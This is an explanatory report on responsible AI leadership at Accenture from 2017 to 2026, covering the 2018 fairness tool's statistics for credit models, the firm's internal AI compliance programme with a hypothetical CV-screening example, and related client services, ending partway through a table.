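# Responsible AI leadership at Accenture, from Rumman Chowdhury to Arnab Chakraborty

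## Accenture's responsible AI leaders and what the job involves

Accenture is a consulting and technology company headquartered in Dublin. It advises companies and governments, builds their computer systems and runs some of their operations. *'It's like a marriage'* (Wiggins, 2025) put its workforce at about 800,000. More and more of what it sells involves AI. In October 2026 the company reported quarterly revenue of $18.7 billion, and its chief executive, Julie Sweet, told investors that AI was "now embedded across all of our work", according to *Accenture CEO* (Fairfield, 2026). More than 400 clients had begun their first advanced AI work with the firm in that financial year. The Irish Times (2026), in *Will Dublin-headquartered Accenture survive or thrive in the age of AI?*, described the company as betting that businesses will badly need its help to roll out the technology.

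Since 2017 Accenture has employed someone to consider what could go wrong with AI. Rumman Chowdhury did this from January 2017 to November 2020, and Ray Eitel-Porter then led the work until 2024. On 14 May 2024 Accenture made Arnab Chakraborty its first Chief Responsible AI Officer.

The motive is partly commercial. A bank that suspects its lending model treats women unfairly may never take the model beyond a trial, and Accenture then loses the larger contract. Chakraborty told David Cushman of the analyst firm HFS Research that missing controls were one of the main reasons companies stayed stuck at the pilot stage. Chowdhury had made much the same case in SiliconANGLE's *Meet the social scientist ushering in an era of ethical responsibility* (2019): "Brakes help a car go faster." Accenture can also charge for advice on the risks of AI.

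Responsible AI is Accenture's name for the whole field. Accenture (2024) defined it as deliberate action to design, deploy and use AI so that it creates value and trust, while protecting against its risks. Assurance is the narrower activity of checking an AI system, or an organisation's controls over its systems, and reporting the result to someone who relies on it. A consultant who helps a bank redesign its lending model is doing responsible AI work, while one who tests the finished model and reports the results to the bank's board is providing assurance. The board will want to know whether the consultant providing assurance gains from a good result.

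### Rumman Chowdhury, 2017 to 2020

Chowdhury came to the job as a social scientist who could program. She holds two undergraduate degrees from MIT, a master's in quantitative methods from Columbia and a doctorate in political science from the University of California, San Diego, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Rumman Chowdhury*. She had worked as a data scientist since 2013.

When Accenture hired Chowdhury to lead its responsible AI work, "nobody knew what it actually meant or what it would entail," she told Joshua New in 2018, in *5 Q's for Rumman Chowdhury, Global Lead for Responsible AI at Accenture*. Her employers knew only that AI would affect everything the firm did, and they wanted someone who understood both the technology and how people and institutions react to it. She spent the first year raising awareness. In the second she turned to practice, because people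 who now agreed that they should be ethical were asking what that meant. Her mandate, as she described it, was to "build solutions and create a business out of it". One result was a fairness tool, software for finding and reducing a model's unequal treatment of groups. She hoped to follow it with a new prototype every quarter, but said the team might miss that target.

Chowdhury deliberately chose the word "responsible" over "ethical". She did not think it was her place to tell companies what morality is, so she began by asking a client about its stated values and then worked out what they implied for its AI. One client, a bank, was concerned not only about regulation but also about AI's effect on jobs, a worry that came from its own code of business ethics. She left questions of law to compliance staff and focused on conduct that is bad but legal. Her example was an image search for chief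 executives that returns mostly white men. The results reflect the world as it is, and someone has to decide whether they should. Chowdhury thought such decisions were too weighty for an engineer to make alone and wanted direction from senior leaders.

This method is limited because the client's own values set the standard. An applicant whom the model turns down for a loan had no part in writing the bank's code of ethics. Chowdhury's partial answer, which she gave to SiliconANGLE, was that developers should bring in outsiders who know the people affected, such as a local community group or the American Civil Liberties Union. She also warned of "moral outsourcing", in which employees pass responsibility on to their organisation because they feel like cogs in it. WashingtonExec's *AI Expert and Data Scientist Rumman Chowdhury's Strategic Launchpad to Ethical AI* (2019) recounts a media roundtable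 in March 2019 at which she described two trends among companies adopting AI. Some were building up "ethical debt", a term presumably modelled on the technical debt that programmers build up when they put off repairs. Others were leaving AI's potential unused because they could not deal with the ethical consequences. She considered avoiding fear-mongering a major part of her job.

Chowdhury's team spent much of its time interpreting between a client's data scientists, lawyers and executives, who often could not understand one another. MIT Technology Review's *Worried About Your Firm's AI Ethics?* (2021) reported that auditing a single model this way could take months, and linked her departure to that slowness. She left in November 2020 to found Parity AI, a start-up whose tools aimed to cut an audit to a few weeks. Twitter hired her team within about two months, and she went on to direct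 the company's group for machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability, as she explained in Tech Brew's *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment* (2021).

### Ray Eitel-Porter and the years to 2024

Accenture's next responsible AI leader, Eitel-Porter, had joined the firm in 2013 and had run both its UK Applied Intelligence practice and its responsible AI group for Europe, according to TechTarget's *Ray Eitel-Porter*. It is unclear how soon he took over from Chowdhury, but he held the global post by October 2022, when *How executives can prioritize ethical innovation and data safety in A.I* (Gill, 2022) named him as managing director and global lead for responsible AI. IRM UK's speaker biography, *Ray Eitel-Porter*, also says he led the global practice, and credits him with establishing Accenture's own AI governance programme. He gave up his full-time role in 2024 and stayed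 on as a senior adviser.

That programme, which began in 2022, widened the job. Chowdhury's interviews are almost all about clients, whereas Eitel-Porter also had to govern the AI that Accenture itself used. He described the work as management more than mathematics. At the Fortune event that Gill covered, he sorted it into four "pillars":

- principles and governance
- policies and controls
- technology and platforms
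- culture and training

He said the pillars came from work with clients, most of whom already had principles but were struggling to apply them. In an Accenture survey of 850 senior executives, 77% called responsible AI a top priority, but 6% had made it part of their operations.

Chakraborty later cited newer Accenture research that found a wider gap, with 96% of executives treating AI risk as a priority and 2% of companies fully prepared. The change from 6% to 2% doesn't show that companies became less prepared, since the surveys may have used different questions or standards. Accenture also sells services intended to close the gap its surveys measure.

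### Arnab Chakraborty's appointment

Chakraborty spent his career before 2024 building and selling data and AI services. He studied mechanical engineering at the National Institute of Technology Rourkela and took an MBA in Mumbai, according to Leaders Magazine's *Responsible AI*. He spent several years at Hewlett-Packard before joining Accenture in November 2012, according to GovConWire's *Arnab Chakraborty Appointed 1st Chief Responsible AI Officer at Accenture*. At Accenture he led the data and AI business in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, set up the practice in Silicon Valley and ran the North American business. He holds ten patents in machine learning. An undated biography from Upwardly Global, a charity he supports, gives him the older title of global responsible AI lead, so he may have taken over from Eitel-Porter before Accenture created the new title.

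Chakraborty is responsible for strategy, Accenture's responsible AI services, and relationships with clients' top executives, technology suppliers and research partners. Accenture announced his appointment together with an expansion of those services. He also sponsors the internal compliance programme and speaks to governments about regulation, including at a US Senate forum.

The technology and its risks had changed since Chowdhury's time. When HFS Research asked Chakraborty about the risks of generative AI, he first cited language models' false statements, which sound as confident as their true ones, then bias absorbed from internet data, and then security and leaks of private information. He describes the job in more openly commercial terms than she did. He told Leaders Magazine in 2025 that the role matters "not just for governance, but for shaping business strategy itself", and he wanted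 it to turn responsible AI into a competitive advantage.

The post has become more senior. A conference biography from MIT Technology Review lists Chowdhury as a Senior Principal, and a podcast listing on Podfriend calls her a Managing Director, so she was probably promoted while at Accenture. Chakraborty was already a Senior Managing Director when he became Chief Responsible AI Officer. The post's place in the firm has changed much less. Chowdhury worked in Accenture Applied Intelligence, then the firm's analytics and AI business, and Chakraborty's post belongs to the Data and AI practice. Both advised clients, Chowdhury often on one model at a time and Chakraborty through a catalogue of services and talks with boards. Their responsibilities within Accenture differ more. The company added commitments on AI to its Code of Business Ethics in 2017, Chowdhury's first year, though her part in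 that is unclear. Chakraborty is responsible for a programme that covers the entire workforce.

### A post inside the practice that sells AI

Chakraborty told HFS Research that Sweet directly sponsors his post, that it sits within the Data and AI practice, and that Accenture asked him to build it out "as a business focus". He put the practice at 69,000 AI practitioners in 2025. Accenture had announced a $3 billion investment in it in June 2023, according to the business school IMD. The firm has had a separate Chief AI Officer, Lan Guan, since late 2023, so promoting AI and answering for its risks are separate jobs at the top. At a lower level, one managing director in Europe has led both the responsible AI practice and the Generative AI Studios, according to the R.AI.SE Summit's *Laetitia Cailleteau*.

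This arrangement makes good practical sense. A reviewer in a distant legal department often sees a system only after the client has signed and the engineers have chosen their data, when changes are expensive. Someone inside the practice can be involved from the start. Chakraborty also wants to replace questionnaires with technical testing, which requires engineers, and the practice has them. Ryan Whelan, Accenture's head of cyber intelligence, gave a related reason in *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer* (Alspach, 2026). He said that directors should discuss the risk of AI in the same conversation as the business gains, and that in most companies they do not.

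The first argument against this arrangement is that the practice grows when clients buy more AI, so an officer who tells a client to drop a project takes revenue from close colleagues. The May 2024 announcement listed services, investments and training, but mentioned no power to stop a project. Krishna Gade, the head of the monitoring company Fiddler AI, pointed out at the 2022 Fortune event that risk management teams at banks review AI processes. Such teams are normally separate from sales staff. Sweet's sponsorship helps because it lets Chakraborty bypass the practice's leaders, but she also tells investors that AI is "a tailwind for Accenture".

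Chowdhury's last research at Accenture was about what companies need to succeed at responsible AI. She later summarized it for Tech Brew as access to leadership, how a company measures success, and how it reacts to a bad situation. Chakraborty's post does well on access. It looks weaker on measurement, because the figures he and Accenture cite in public are mostly counts of projects, practitioners and employees covered, which would rise whether or not the AI got any safer. His interviews describe no incident by which to judge the company's reaction.

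The placement therefore suits building controls into a client's project. It suits assurance much less well, because the person who relies on a check would prefer a checker with nothing else to sell. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, handles the company's most prominent assurance contract, which is to evaluate the AI developer Anthropic from the inside, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

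### The Telstra venture and the post in December 2026

Chakraborty has a second job helping to run a joint venture between Accenture and Telstra, Australia's biggest telecommunications company, to speed up Telstra's use of AI. Accenture (2025) announced the proposed venture in January 2025, and it started on 1 April. According to Wiggins, Accenture owns 60% of the venture, which began with about 1,200 staff and is due to last seven years, costing Telstra about A$100 million a year. Chakraborty moved from Chicago to Melbourne in late 2024 for the role but remained a US employee of Accenture.

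Sources differ on his title there. The Lucy Family Institute's *RISE AI Conference* calls him the venture's CEO. Wiggins calls him co-CEO alongside Telstra's Dayle Stevens, and so does the University of Notre Dame's *AI Powered Enterprise Reinvention*, an account of the same October 2025 conference. Co-CEO is almost certainly right, since the two companies had promised joint leadership from the start.

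He probably still holds the responsible AI post as well. In May 2025, Wiggins described him as having "most recently" held it, which suggested he had moved on. But Lichtenberg (2025), in *Accenture exec gets real on transformation*, still gave him the title that December, and MWC Barcelona's undated biography, *Arnab Chakraborty*, lists both jobs. Accenture does not appear to have named a successor by early December 2026, though the last dated confirmation that he holds the post is a year old.

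Chakraborty's double role makes the problem of placement worse. Telstra formed the venture to finish its five-year AI plan in two years, and a Telstra executive said Accenture wanted a "reference customer" it could show to others. Chakraborty therefore has strong reasons to want the project to move fast and look good, yet he has also said that Accenture will help Telstra write its ethical standards and guardrails. However, someone who has run a large deployment learns which controls staff actually follow, and Stevens shares the decisions. Accenture's people on the venture cannot work for any other telecommunications company while it lasts. If that rule applies to Chakraborty, the firm's chief adviser on responsible AI cannot advise the rest of that industry.

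Before the venture, Chakraborty told HFS Research that companies should give responsible AI a dedicated leader: "It's not a plus-one. It is the job." In 2026, Whelan asked whether companies had somebody "specifically tasked" with looking at the risk of new AI systems every day. An executive who also runs a 1,200-person venture from Melbourne can hardly meet that standard alone, so much of the daily work must fall to deputies.

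## Testing a client's model for bias with the 2018 fairness tool

Accenture called Chowdhury's tool the Fairness Evaluation Tool. It works on classification models, which sort people into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". Chowdhury, Caryn Tan, Deborah Santiago and Benjamin Jones described it in an August 2018 technical paper, which Accenture printed as an appendix to a 2019 policy submission to NIST, the US standards agency. They wanted to turn academic methods into something that an ordinary data science team could run and a manager could discuss, and they did not claim to introduce new statistics.

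### Five days at the Alan Turing Institute

The work began in April 2018, when fourteen people, mostly early-career researchers, spent five days at the Alan Turing Institute in London on a problem set by Accenture. According to the institute's *Data Study Group Final Report*, Accenture wanted them to organize the literature on fairness into a manageable form and design charts to help people discuss it. Bank credit was the test case. The group included a particle physicist and several neuroscientists, and Tan took part for Accenture. Most of the formulas and charts in the August paper come from that week.

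The group advised more research and testing before anyone used these ideas in decisions about people. Accenture presented the tool at CogX, a London AI conference, less than two months later. The Alan Turing Institute published the group's report in February 2019.

Accenture used three criteria to choose among the academic methods. A scalable method gives consistent results as demand grows, without slowing work down. A generalizable method is one that a typical data scientist could understand and run with little training. An integrable method produces output that fits into the machine learning systems clients already have.

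These tests ruled out counterfactual fairness, under which a decision is fair if the same person would have received it as a member of a different group. To check this for a woman who is refused a loan, an analyst must work out how her salary, job and credit history would have differed had she been a man. That requires a map of cause and effect, which few data scientists learn to draw and which gets much harder to draw as models grow more complex. The Alan Turing Institute's group had also left the method out as too complex, but thought it had the potential to "meaningfully redress unfairness". All three of Accenture's tests concern convenience for the client rather than how well a method protects applicants, although a method can't protect applicants if the bank can't run it.

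### Finding the variables that reveal gender

The team tried its methods on a public data set that fairness researchers often use. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) describes 1,000 bank customers by 20 attributes, such as savings and employment, and labels each customer a good or bad credit risk.

Deleting gender from such data does not stop a model from discriminating, because other variables carry the same information. Salary and profession are obvious examples, and the paper adds shoe size. The tool therefore begins by asking the user to name the sensitive variables, meaning the personal attributes on which decisions should not unfairly depend. It then calculates the mutual information between each pair of variables, which is how much knowing one tells you about the other:

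MI(X₁; X₂) = Σ p(x₁, x₂) · log( p(x₁, x₂) / (p(x₁) · p(x₂)) )

Here p(x₁, x₂) is the share of customers with a particular pair of values, p(x₁) and p(x₂) are the shares with each value separately, and the sum runs over all pairs of values. If two variables are unrelated, the joint share equals the product of the separate shares, so every logarithm is zero and so is the total. The formula works only for variables with discrete values, so the team sorted continuous ones into at most five bins of equal size. The largest possible result depends on which two variables are compared. The Turing group corrected for this by dividing the result by the smaller of the two variables' entropies (a measure of how unpredictable each variable is), which gives a scale from 0 to 1.

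Suppose that half of 1,000 applicants are women, and that 80% of the women and 20% of the men work part-time. The mutual information between gender and part-time work is 0.193 using natural logarithms, or 0.28 on the scale from 0 to 1. To test whether a link could be due to chance, the team multiplied the mutual information by twice the number of customers. That gives 385 in this example, and anything above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A link one-fiftieth as strong would still be significant, so a user should check a link's size as well as its significance.

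Mutual information only measures a relationship and doesn't change the data. But Insurance Journal's *Accenture Offers Way to Erase Gender, Racial, Ethnic Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported Chowdhury as saying that the technique "essentially eliminates the bias in algorithms". She may have been describing the tool's separate step of repairing the data. In CRN's *Accenture Working On 'AI Fairness Tool' As Part Of Larger Machine-Learning Ethics*, she said the tool shows the relationship and then "actually removes that bias from the variable", but she also said "there's still bias" afterwards, spread evenly across groups.

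Looking at pairs of variables can also miss combined effects. Job, savings and housing might each be only weakly related to a person's gender but together reveal it.

### Measuring disparate impact and repairing the data

The tool deals with combinations of variables by training a model to predict gender from all the other variables. The idea comes from US discrimination law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required test scores and diplomas closely linked to race, even though its rules never mentioned race. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a rule that doesn't mention particular groups leads to unequal outcomes for them. Under the commonly used 80% rule, a process is suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) tied this rule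 to how well somebody can predict a person's group from other data.

An invented example of a bank shows the connection. Group A has 600 applicants, of whom 450 would repay a loan and 150 would default. Group B has 400, of whom 240 would repay and 160 would default. In group A, the bank's model approves 405 of the applicants who would repay and 45 of those who would default. In group B, it approves 168 who would repay and 16 who would default. It therefore approves 75% of group A and 46% of group B. Group B's approval rate is 61% of group A's, so the bank fails the 80% rule.

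Now suppose somebody sees only the decisions, and guesses that everyone approved belongs to A and everyone refused belongs to B. The guess is wrong for 25% of group A and 46% of group B. The balanced error rate is the average of the two:

BER = ½ × ( P(guess B | group A) + P(guess A | group B) )

The balanced error rate for this bank is 35.5%. A rate of 50% means the guesses are no better than a coin toss, and zero means they are always right. Averaging by group matters because someone who always guessed the larger group would be wrong about only 40% of these applicants, but would still have a balanced error rate of 50%. Feldman and colleagues proved that a bank can break the 80% rule only if somebody could guess applicants' groups with a balanced error rate of ½ − β/8 or less, where β is the share of the disadvantaged group that the bank approves. In the example β is 46%, so the limit is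 44.25%, and the bank's rate of 35.5% is well below it.

In a real test, the guesser is a model trained on all the non-sensitive data. If even the best such model stays above the limit, no decision rule that approves the same share of group B can break the 80% rule. Accenture's paper warns that a poor model may miss a link and give a biased data set a clean result. The paper also misprints the formula, as does the Turing report that the formula came from, by adding up the correct guesses instead of the errors. Anyone who programmed the printed version would pass exactly the data sets that reveal gender most clearly.

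If the data fail, the tool can "repair" them. The repair keeps each person's rank within their own group but gives people of equal rank the same value. Feldman and colleagues illustrated this with made-up exam scores, in which women average 550 and men 400. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are equally far ahead of their own groups, so both receive 625. Since a full repair can badly damage a model's accuracy, the user may choose a partial one:

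new value = (1 − λ) × original value + λ × fully repaired value

With λ at one half, the woman's score becomes 687.5 and the man's 562.5. The tool charts how accuracy changes as λ rises. Accenture suggested that the client might need to collect new data if reaching an acceptable level of fairness reduces accuracy too much.

The method repairs each variable separately, so combinations of repaired values may still reveal a person's group. It also works only on variables whose values have a natural order, which excludes variables such as the purpose of a loan.

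A more serious problem with the paper's demonstration is that the German data does not reliably identify gender. The team repaired the data for gender and published charts in which the categories were clustered before the repair and mixed together after it. The data set records sex and marital status in a single column, and its documentation was wrong. A corrected version, UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), warns that sex "cannot be recovered" from that column because single men share a code with women who are not single. The charts therefore show at most that the repair can hide some division between customers other than gender. The correction appeared more than a year after Accenture's paper, and many others made the same mistake. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) found that researchers kept extracting sex from the column after the correction, and *First-See-Then-Design*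 (2026) still does so.

### Equalising leniency

The tool's remaining step changes the decisions and leaves the data alone. A credit model usually estimates the probability that an applicant will repay, and the bank approves everyone above a threshold. The false positive rate, which Accenture called leniency, is here the share of future defaulters who get loans. Under equalised leniency, the user picks one false positive rate and the tool sets a separate threshold for each group to achieve it. The team demonstrated this with customers under 30 and those aged 30 or over, so the faulty gender column did not affect the comparison.

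At the invented bank, defaulters in group A are three times as likely to get a loan as those in group B. The bank raises the threshold for A and lowers it for B until both false positive rates are 20%.

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 405 of 450 | 387 of 450 | 168 of 240 | 192 of 240 |
| Defaulters approved | 45 of 150 | 30 of 150 | 16 of 160 | 32 of 160 |
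| False positive rate | 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of repayers approved | 90% | 86% | 70% | 80% |
| Precision (share of approved applicants who repay) | 90.0% | 92.8% | 91.3% | 85.7% |

The German data come with a cost scale of 5 units for each bad loan and 1 for each good applicant refused. Before the change, the invented bank makes 61 bad loans and refuses 117 good applicants, which costs it 422 units. Afterwards it makes 62 bad loans and refuses 111 good applicants, which costs 421. Group B's approval rate rises to 81% of group A's, so the bank now just passes the 80% rule as well. Accenture reported that some adjustments to the German data also lowered the bank's costs. Whether an adjustment saves money depends heavily on the scale, though. If a bad loan cost more than six times as much as a lost good customer, the change would raise the invented bank's costs.

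Some applicants are also worse off. Eighteen people in group A who would have repaid no longer get a loan. Sixteen more people in group B get loans they will default on, which can harm them as well as the bank.

Precision has also moved apart. It was nearly equal before the correction, at 90.0% and 91.3%, and is now 92.8% and 85.7%. This is an instance of a theorem that Accenture cites in its paper. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and showed that for any group

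FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate and PPV is precision. In the loan example, p is the share of the group who would repay, and FNR is the share of those repayers whom the bank refuses. The first fraction is 3 for group A and 1.5 for group B. With equal false positive rates, the bank could equalise precision only by approving group B's repayers at twice the rate of group A's, which would treat good applicants very unequally. As long as the groups repay at different rates and the model makes mistakes, the bank cannot equalise FPR, PPV and FNR at once.

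The tool's publicity obscured this choice. Insurance Journal and CRN both reported that the tool checks for "predictive parity", a name Accenture's paper sometimes uses for the leniency step. In Chouldechova's paper, the term means equal precision, which the invented bank gave up. A client who asked for predictive parity in that sense could have received something close to the opposite.

Accenture preferred false positive rates mainly because the bank would have fewer defaults in the favoured group and more business from the other. The Alan Turing Institute's group also argued that the false positive rate is the only measure a bank can keep tracking once the model is in use, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. This argument seems mistaken, because the false positive rate is a share of all would-be defaulters, and the bank cannot count the ones it refused.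 It can instead measure precision among the customers it approved.

With separate thresholds, two people with the same predicted chance of repaying may also get different decisions because of their group. US law treats intentional discrimination (disparate treatment) separately from disparate impact, and Feldman and colleagues noted that their repair resembled selection practices that had come under legal scrutiny. A bank would need legal advice before using either correction.

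When the team required the model to make errors equally often in both groups, its overall accuracy rose. Accenture called this "a welcome but unexpected result", suggested that some groups were gaining access to credit they had lacked, and promised to investigate. The paper reports the gain under equalised leniency, but The Alan Turing Institute's account shows that it came from a different technique, which builds the fairness requirement into the model's training. The gain is therefore not evidence that moving thresholds makes a model more accurate. The data set is also small enough that a modest gain could be due to chance.

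### Who decides what is fair

The user chooses the sensitive variables, the degree of repair and the false positive rate. *Auditing algorithms for bias* (Chowdhury and Mulani, 2018) presents this as deliberate: "Our tool does not simply dictate what is fair." Chowdhury wanted senior leaders to take part in the decision, so the tool shows the consequences in money, which a bank's managers can discuss without knowing statistics. She also told Axios (*New tools are making artificial intelligence more fair*, 2018) that people who are not experienced programmers could use the tool.

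The client sets the standard here too, so a bank that dislikes the cost of fairness can choose a smaller repair. The cost chart counts a wrongly refused applicant only as lost business for the bank and omits the harm to the applicant. The legal test for disparate impact also depends on whether the practice is necessary to the business and whether a reasonable alternative exists. Both questions were outside the paper's scope.

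The tool could also correct properly for only one sensitive variable at a time. Accenture's early results suggested that removing disparate impact on several at once reduced predictive quality too much, so the user had to choose the most "impactful" one. A bank that corrected for gender might leave older applicants, or an ethnic minority, no better off. This is hard to reconcile with a headline about erasing gender, racial and ethnic bias. Chowdhury was more careful. In the same Insurance Journal article, she called it unrealistic to expect a "push-button solution" and said the tool's value lay in showing the trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

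### The Allied Irish Banks pilot and what became of the tool

SiliconANGLE reported in February 2019 that Chowdhury's team was using the tool. The only client Accenture has named is Allied Irish Banks, one of Ireland's largest lenders. Accenture's *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a poster for a company symposium, says the two firms piloted the tool together and the bank involved several disciplines. It lists four people from Accenture and two from the bank, but doesn't give results, identify the model or the groups they tested it for, or say whether the pilot changed the decision for any applicant.

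That poster appears to be the last public description of the tool in use. A later Accenture web page, *AI ethics & governance*, advertised a retail banking case study, "Fairness you can bank on", which was probably the same pilot, but the page did not name the tool. Accenture's *Creating groundbreaking guidelines for responsible AI* (2022) describes its fairness work for banks through Veritas, a consortium it set up with Singapore's central bank. According to Accenture's *Evolving financial services*, this work included extending a method financial firms use to define and assess the fairness of their own systems. Accenture has probably retired the 2018 software as a separate product, though it does not seem to have announced this.

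Competition may be one reason. In September, Fortune (2018) reported that IBM and Google had just unveiled bias-checking tools, that Microsoft was planning one, and that the recruiting start-up Pymetrics was already giving its own away.

The techniques are still in use, although the product is not. *A proposal for a bias and fairness framework that works in practice* (2025), a poster from the consultancy TNP, also moves credit cut-offs to bring error rates for men and women closer together, and puts the cost at about £1.5 million in an illustrative case. Regulators have not settled which measure to use either. ACPR (2026), a discussion paper from the French financial supervisor, concluded that firms cannot entirely standardise their metrics, thresholds and corrections, and must adapt them to the context. It also found that bias tests designed for predictive models cannot be applied directly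 to generative AI, so the 2018 tool would be of little use there.

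## Controlling Accenture's own AI and selling the same service to clients

Accenture began its compliance programme in 2022 to control its own use of AI, and it now sells much the same steps to clients. It presents the programme as proof that its advice works, so the programme's quality also matters to people outside the firm.

### From a code of ethics to a company-wide programme

Accenture made its first written commitments on AI in 2017, when it added them to its Code of Business Ethics. That December it relaunched the Code as a mobile tool with a chatbot that staff could question anonymously, according to Accenture (2017). Such a code sets rules for staff, but it doesn't identify which AI systems the company is running. It can also be too general to help much with a specific decision, such as a recruiter's choice of software. The 2025 edition asks staff to address the ethical and legal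 questions that new technologies raise (Accenture, 2025).

Accenture later published seven principles for its own AI and its work with clients:

- human by design, which means identifying and managing AI's effects on people
- fairness
- transparency, explainability and accuracy
- safety
- accountability
- compliance, data privacy and cybersecurity
- sustainability

These principles still leave the hard choices unresolved. The fairness principle, for example, is that models should treat all groups equitably, but it doesn't specify how to measure this.

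The compliance programme is meant to turn the principles into routine work. Chakraborty oversees it, with the chief executive and the general counsel as sponsors, according to Accenture's *From compliance to confidence*, a 2024 report on companies' readiness for responsible AI. He sits on the programme's steering committee with the general counsel, the chief technology officer and the head of the Data and AI practice. A team from legal, security, procurement, human resources and other departments designed the process. The general counsel's presence is useful because it gives the committee at least one senior member who doesn't run a business that sells AI.

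The board's Audit Committee supervises how Accenture controls its own AI. Accenture's *360° Value Report 2025* (2025) says that management briefs the committee on AI risks at least once a year, and on cybersecurity and data privacy at least twice a year.

### A CV-screening tool goes through the programme

Accenture has described the programme's steps but doesn't appear to have published a case showing one of its own systems going through them. As a hypothetical example, its recruiters in one country might want a tool that scores CVs. This is plausible because Accenture already uses what it calls an "AI-powered skills engine" to help decide whom to hire or retrain.

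The company must first find out that the tool exists. Accenture has standards for buying AI, so a purchase order should prompt a register entry naming the tool's owner and supplier. But if the supplier adds CV scoring to recruitment software that Accenture already uses, nobody places an order, and the new feature may not be registered. Chakraborty told HFS Research that if a company asks what AI it has and gets five different answers, it doesn't have a good grip on its AI.

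The owner then records the tool's purpose, perhaps as "ranks CVs so that recruiters read the strongest first". This may be true at first. But if 400 people apply in a busy month and recruiters read only the top 50, the tool is rejecting the other 350, even though the register still lists it as a way to order the reading.

An AI system's risk rating depends largely on its purpose. Accenture screens its AI uses and assesses the riskier ones in detail, following the approach of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The Act treats software that filters job applications as high-risk, so the CV tool should get the detailed assessment. Accenture hasn't said publicly who rates an individual system or who settles a dispute with its owner.

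In 2024 Accenture reported that it had screened "thousands" of AI uses over the previous year. It didn't say how many it rated high-risk, changed or rejected, which would be much more informative. If a company screened 5,000 uses, 250 of which were truly high-risk, and the screen caught 92% of those, 20 high-risk uses would not get the detailed assessment, even though the reported total of 5,000 screenings would be accurate.

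The next step is to test the tool and reduce the risk. The testers run the CVs of 500 men and 500 women through the tool, which passes 150 of the men and 105 of the women. The women's pass rate is 70% of the men's, so the tool fails the 80% rule. The testers find that the tool penalises career breaks and remove that factor. It then passes 145 men and 125 women, which raises the ratio to 86%. The evidence from this step should include both sets of results and the name of whoever accepted the remaining difference. If that person is the head of recruitment, who wants to fill jobs quickly, the test may not be much of a safeguard. The testers also need to know applicants' gender, which many CVs omit, and they can't infer from a good result for gender that the tool is fair on age or ethnicity.

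AI systems still need checking after release. Chakraborty warned of data drift, in which the information reaching a model stops resembling the data it was built on. For instance, applicants might start writing their CVs with AI. Accenture lists checks on systems after deployment, quality assurance and monitoring of the programme's own effectiveness. Small numbers make this monitoring harder. If 40 women apply in a month and the tool's true pass rate for women is 25%, the number passed could easily vary between 5 and 15 by chance. Reacting to every bad month will therefore raise many false alarms, but waiting for a clear pattern may let unfair treatment of women continue for half a year.

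The people using the tool also need training. Accenture developed mandatory training for the 30,000 employees most directly involved with AI, about 4% of its workforce at the time, and covers responsible AI in its annual ethics course for all employees. In the 2025 financial year, 98% of employees completed that course, but completion doesn't show that a recruiter will question a low score. A better measure would be how often recruiters overrule the tool and whether they are right to do so.

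The only public evidence for nearly all of this is Accenture's own description. No outside body appears to have published a check of the programme, and Accenture hasn't published a failure rate, an incident or an example of a system it refused to release. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the programme has made any AI system safer. It may well be good, since it is large, has senior backing and follows sensible steps.

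Accenture has also said little publicly about controls for AI agents, which take actions as well as giving answers. An agent that rejected candidates and booked interviews would need limits on its permissions, a log of its actions and someone able to reverse them. Accenture's *From compliance to confidence* called monitoring imperative for such systems. In the 2025 financial year, Accenture added staff training on agents and built a calculator for the emissions and costs of generative AI. Accenture's Ryan Whelan wants one executive in each company to answer for the risks of AI and agents. In August 2026 he told Alspach that anyone in that job might feel they were fighting "an uphill battle", and suggested enlisting the general counsel and the chief risk officer.

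### What helps or blocks this work inside companies

Accenture had some research on that uphill battle before it started the programme. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 about their work on responsible AI. Chowdhury was one of the four authors, and Bogdana Rakova worked for both Accenture and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit.

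Most interviewees had little support. Fourteen worked alone, and eleven did the work in their own time, outside their official jobs. Their organisations usually acted only under outside pressure, above all from bad publicity. Interviewees were mostly judged on work that brought in revenue, and they struggled to show the value of preventing harm. Some considered misleading metrics a bigger threat than no metrics.

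Some organisations had begun to do better by giving people official roles, building reviews into normal work, letting staff escalate problems to management and rewarding efforts to educate colleagues. Accenture's programme has several of these features, including paid roles, senior sponsors and a team drawn from many departments. It is less clear that the programme avoids the problem with metrics, since the figures Accenture publishes are mostly counts.

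The researchers also took their early findings to a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to outside board members, to be able to veto a system, with nobody able to overrule them. Accenture hasn't described any such power in its own programme. In the CV example, a veto would matter most after the first test, when the testers had found that the tool disadvantaged women but the recruiters still wanted it.

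This study is useful on obstacles but offers weak evidence about remedies. The researchers found interviewees partly through other interviewees, which tends to select people who know one another and think alike, and 21 of the 26 were in the United States. They recorded only 11 of the interviews and relied on notes for the rest. They didn't measure whether any of the favoured practices reduced harm. A veto is a reasonable idea, but the case for it rests on the opinions of people who chose to attend a workshop on responsible AI.

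### Selling the same steps to clients

When Accenture appointed Chakraborty in May 2024, it also announced more advice on policies and risk, more testing of generative AI, training for clients' boards, and managed services, in which Accenture monitors a client's AI systems and controls for it. Three months later came a platform built with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Accenture (2024) divided it into five offerings that closely match the internal programme. For a client with the same CV tool, they might work like this:

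| Offering | Work on the CV tool | What the client receives |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and principles | Settle who may approve recruitment software, and by what rules | Principles, policies and a list of responsibilities |
| Risk assessment | Find the tool and rate its risk | A register and risk ratings, with comparisons from other industries |
| Testing and risk mitigation | Compare pass rates and correct the tool | Test results and fixes |
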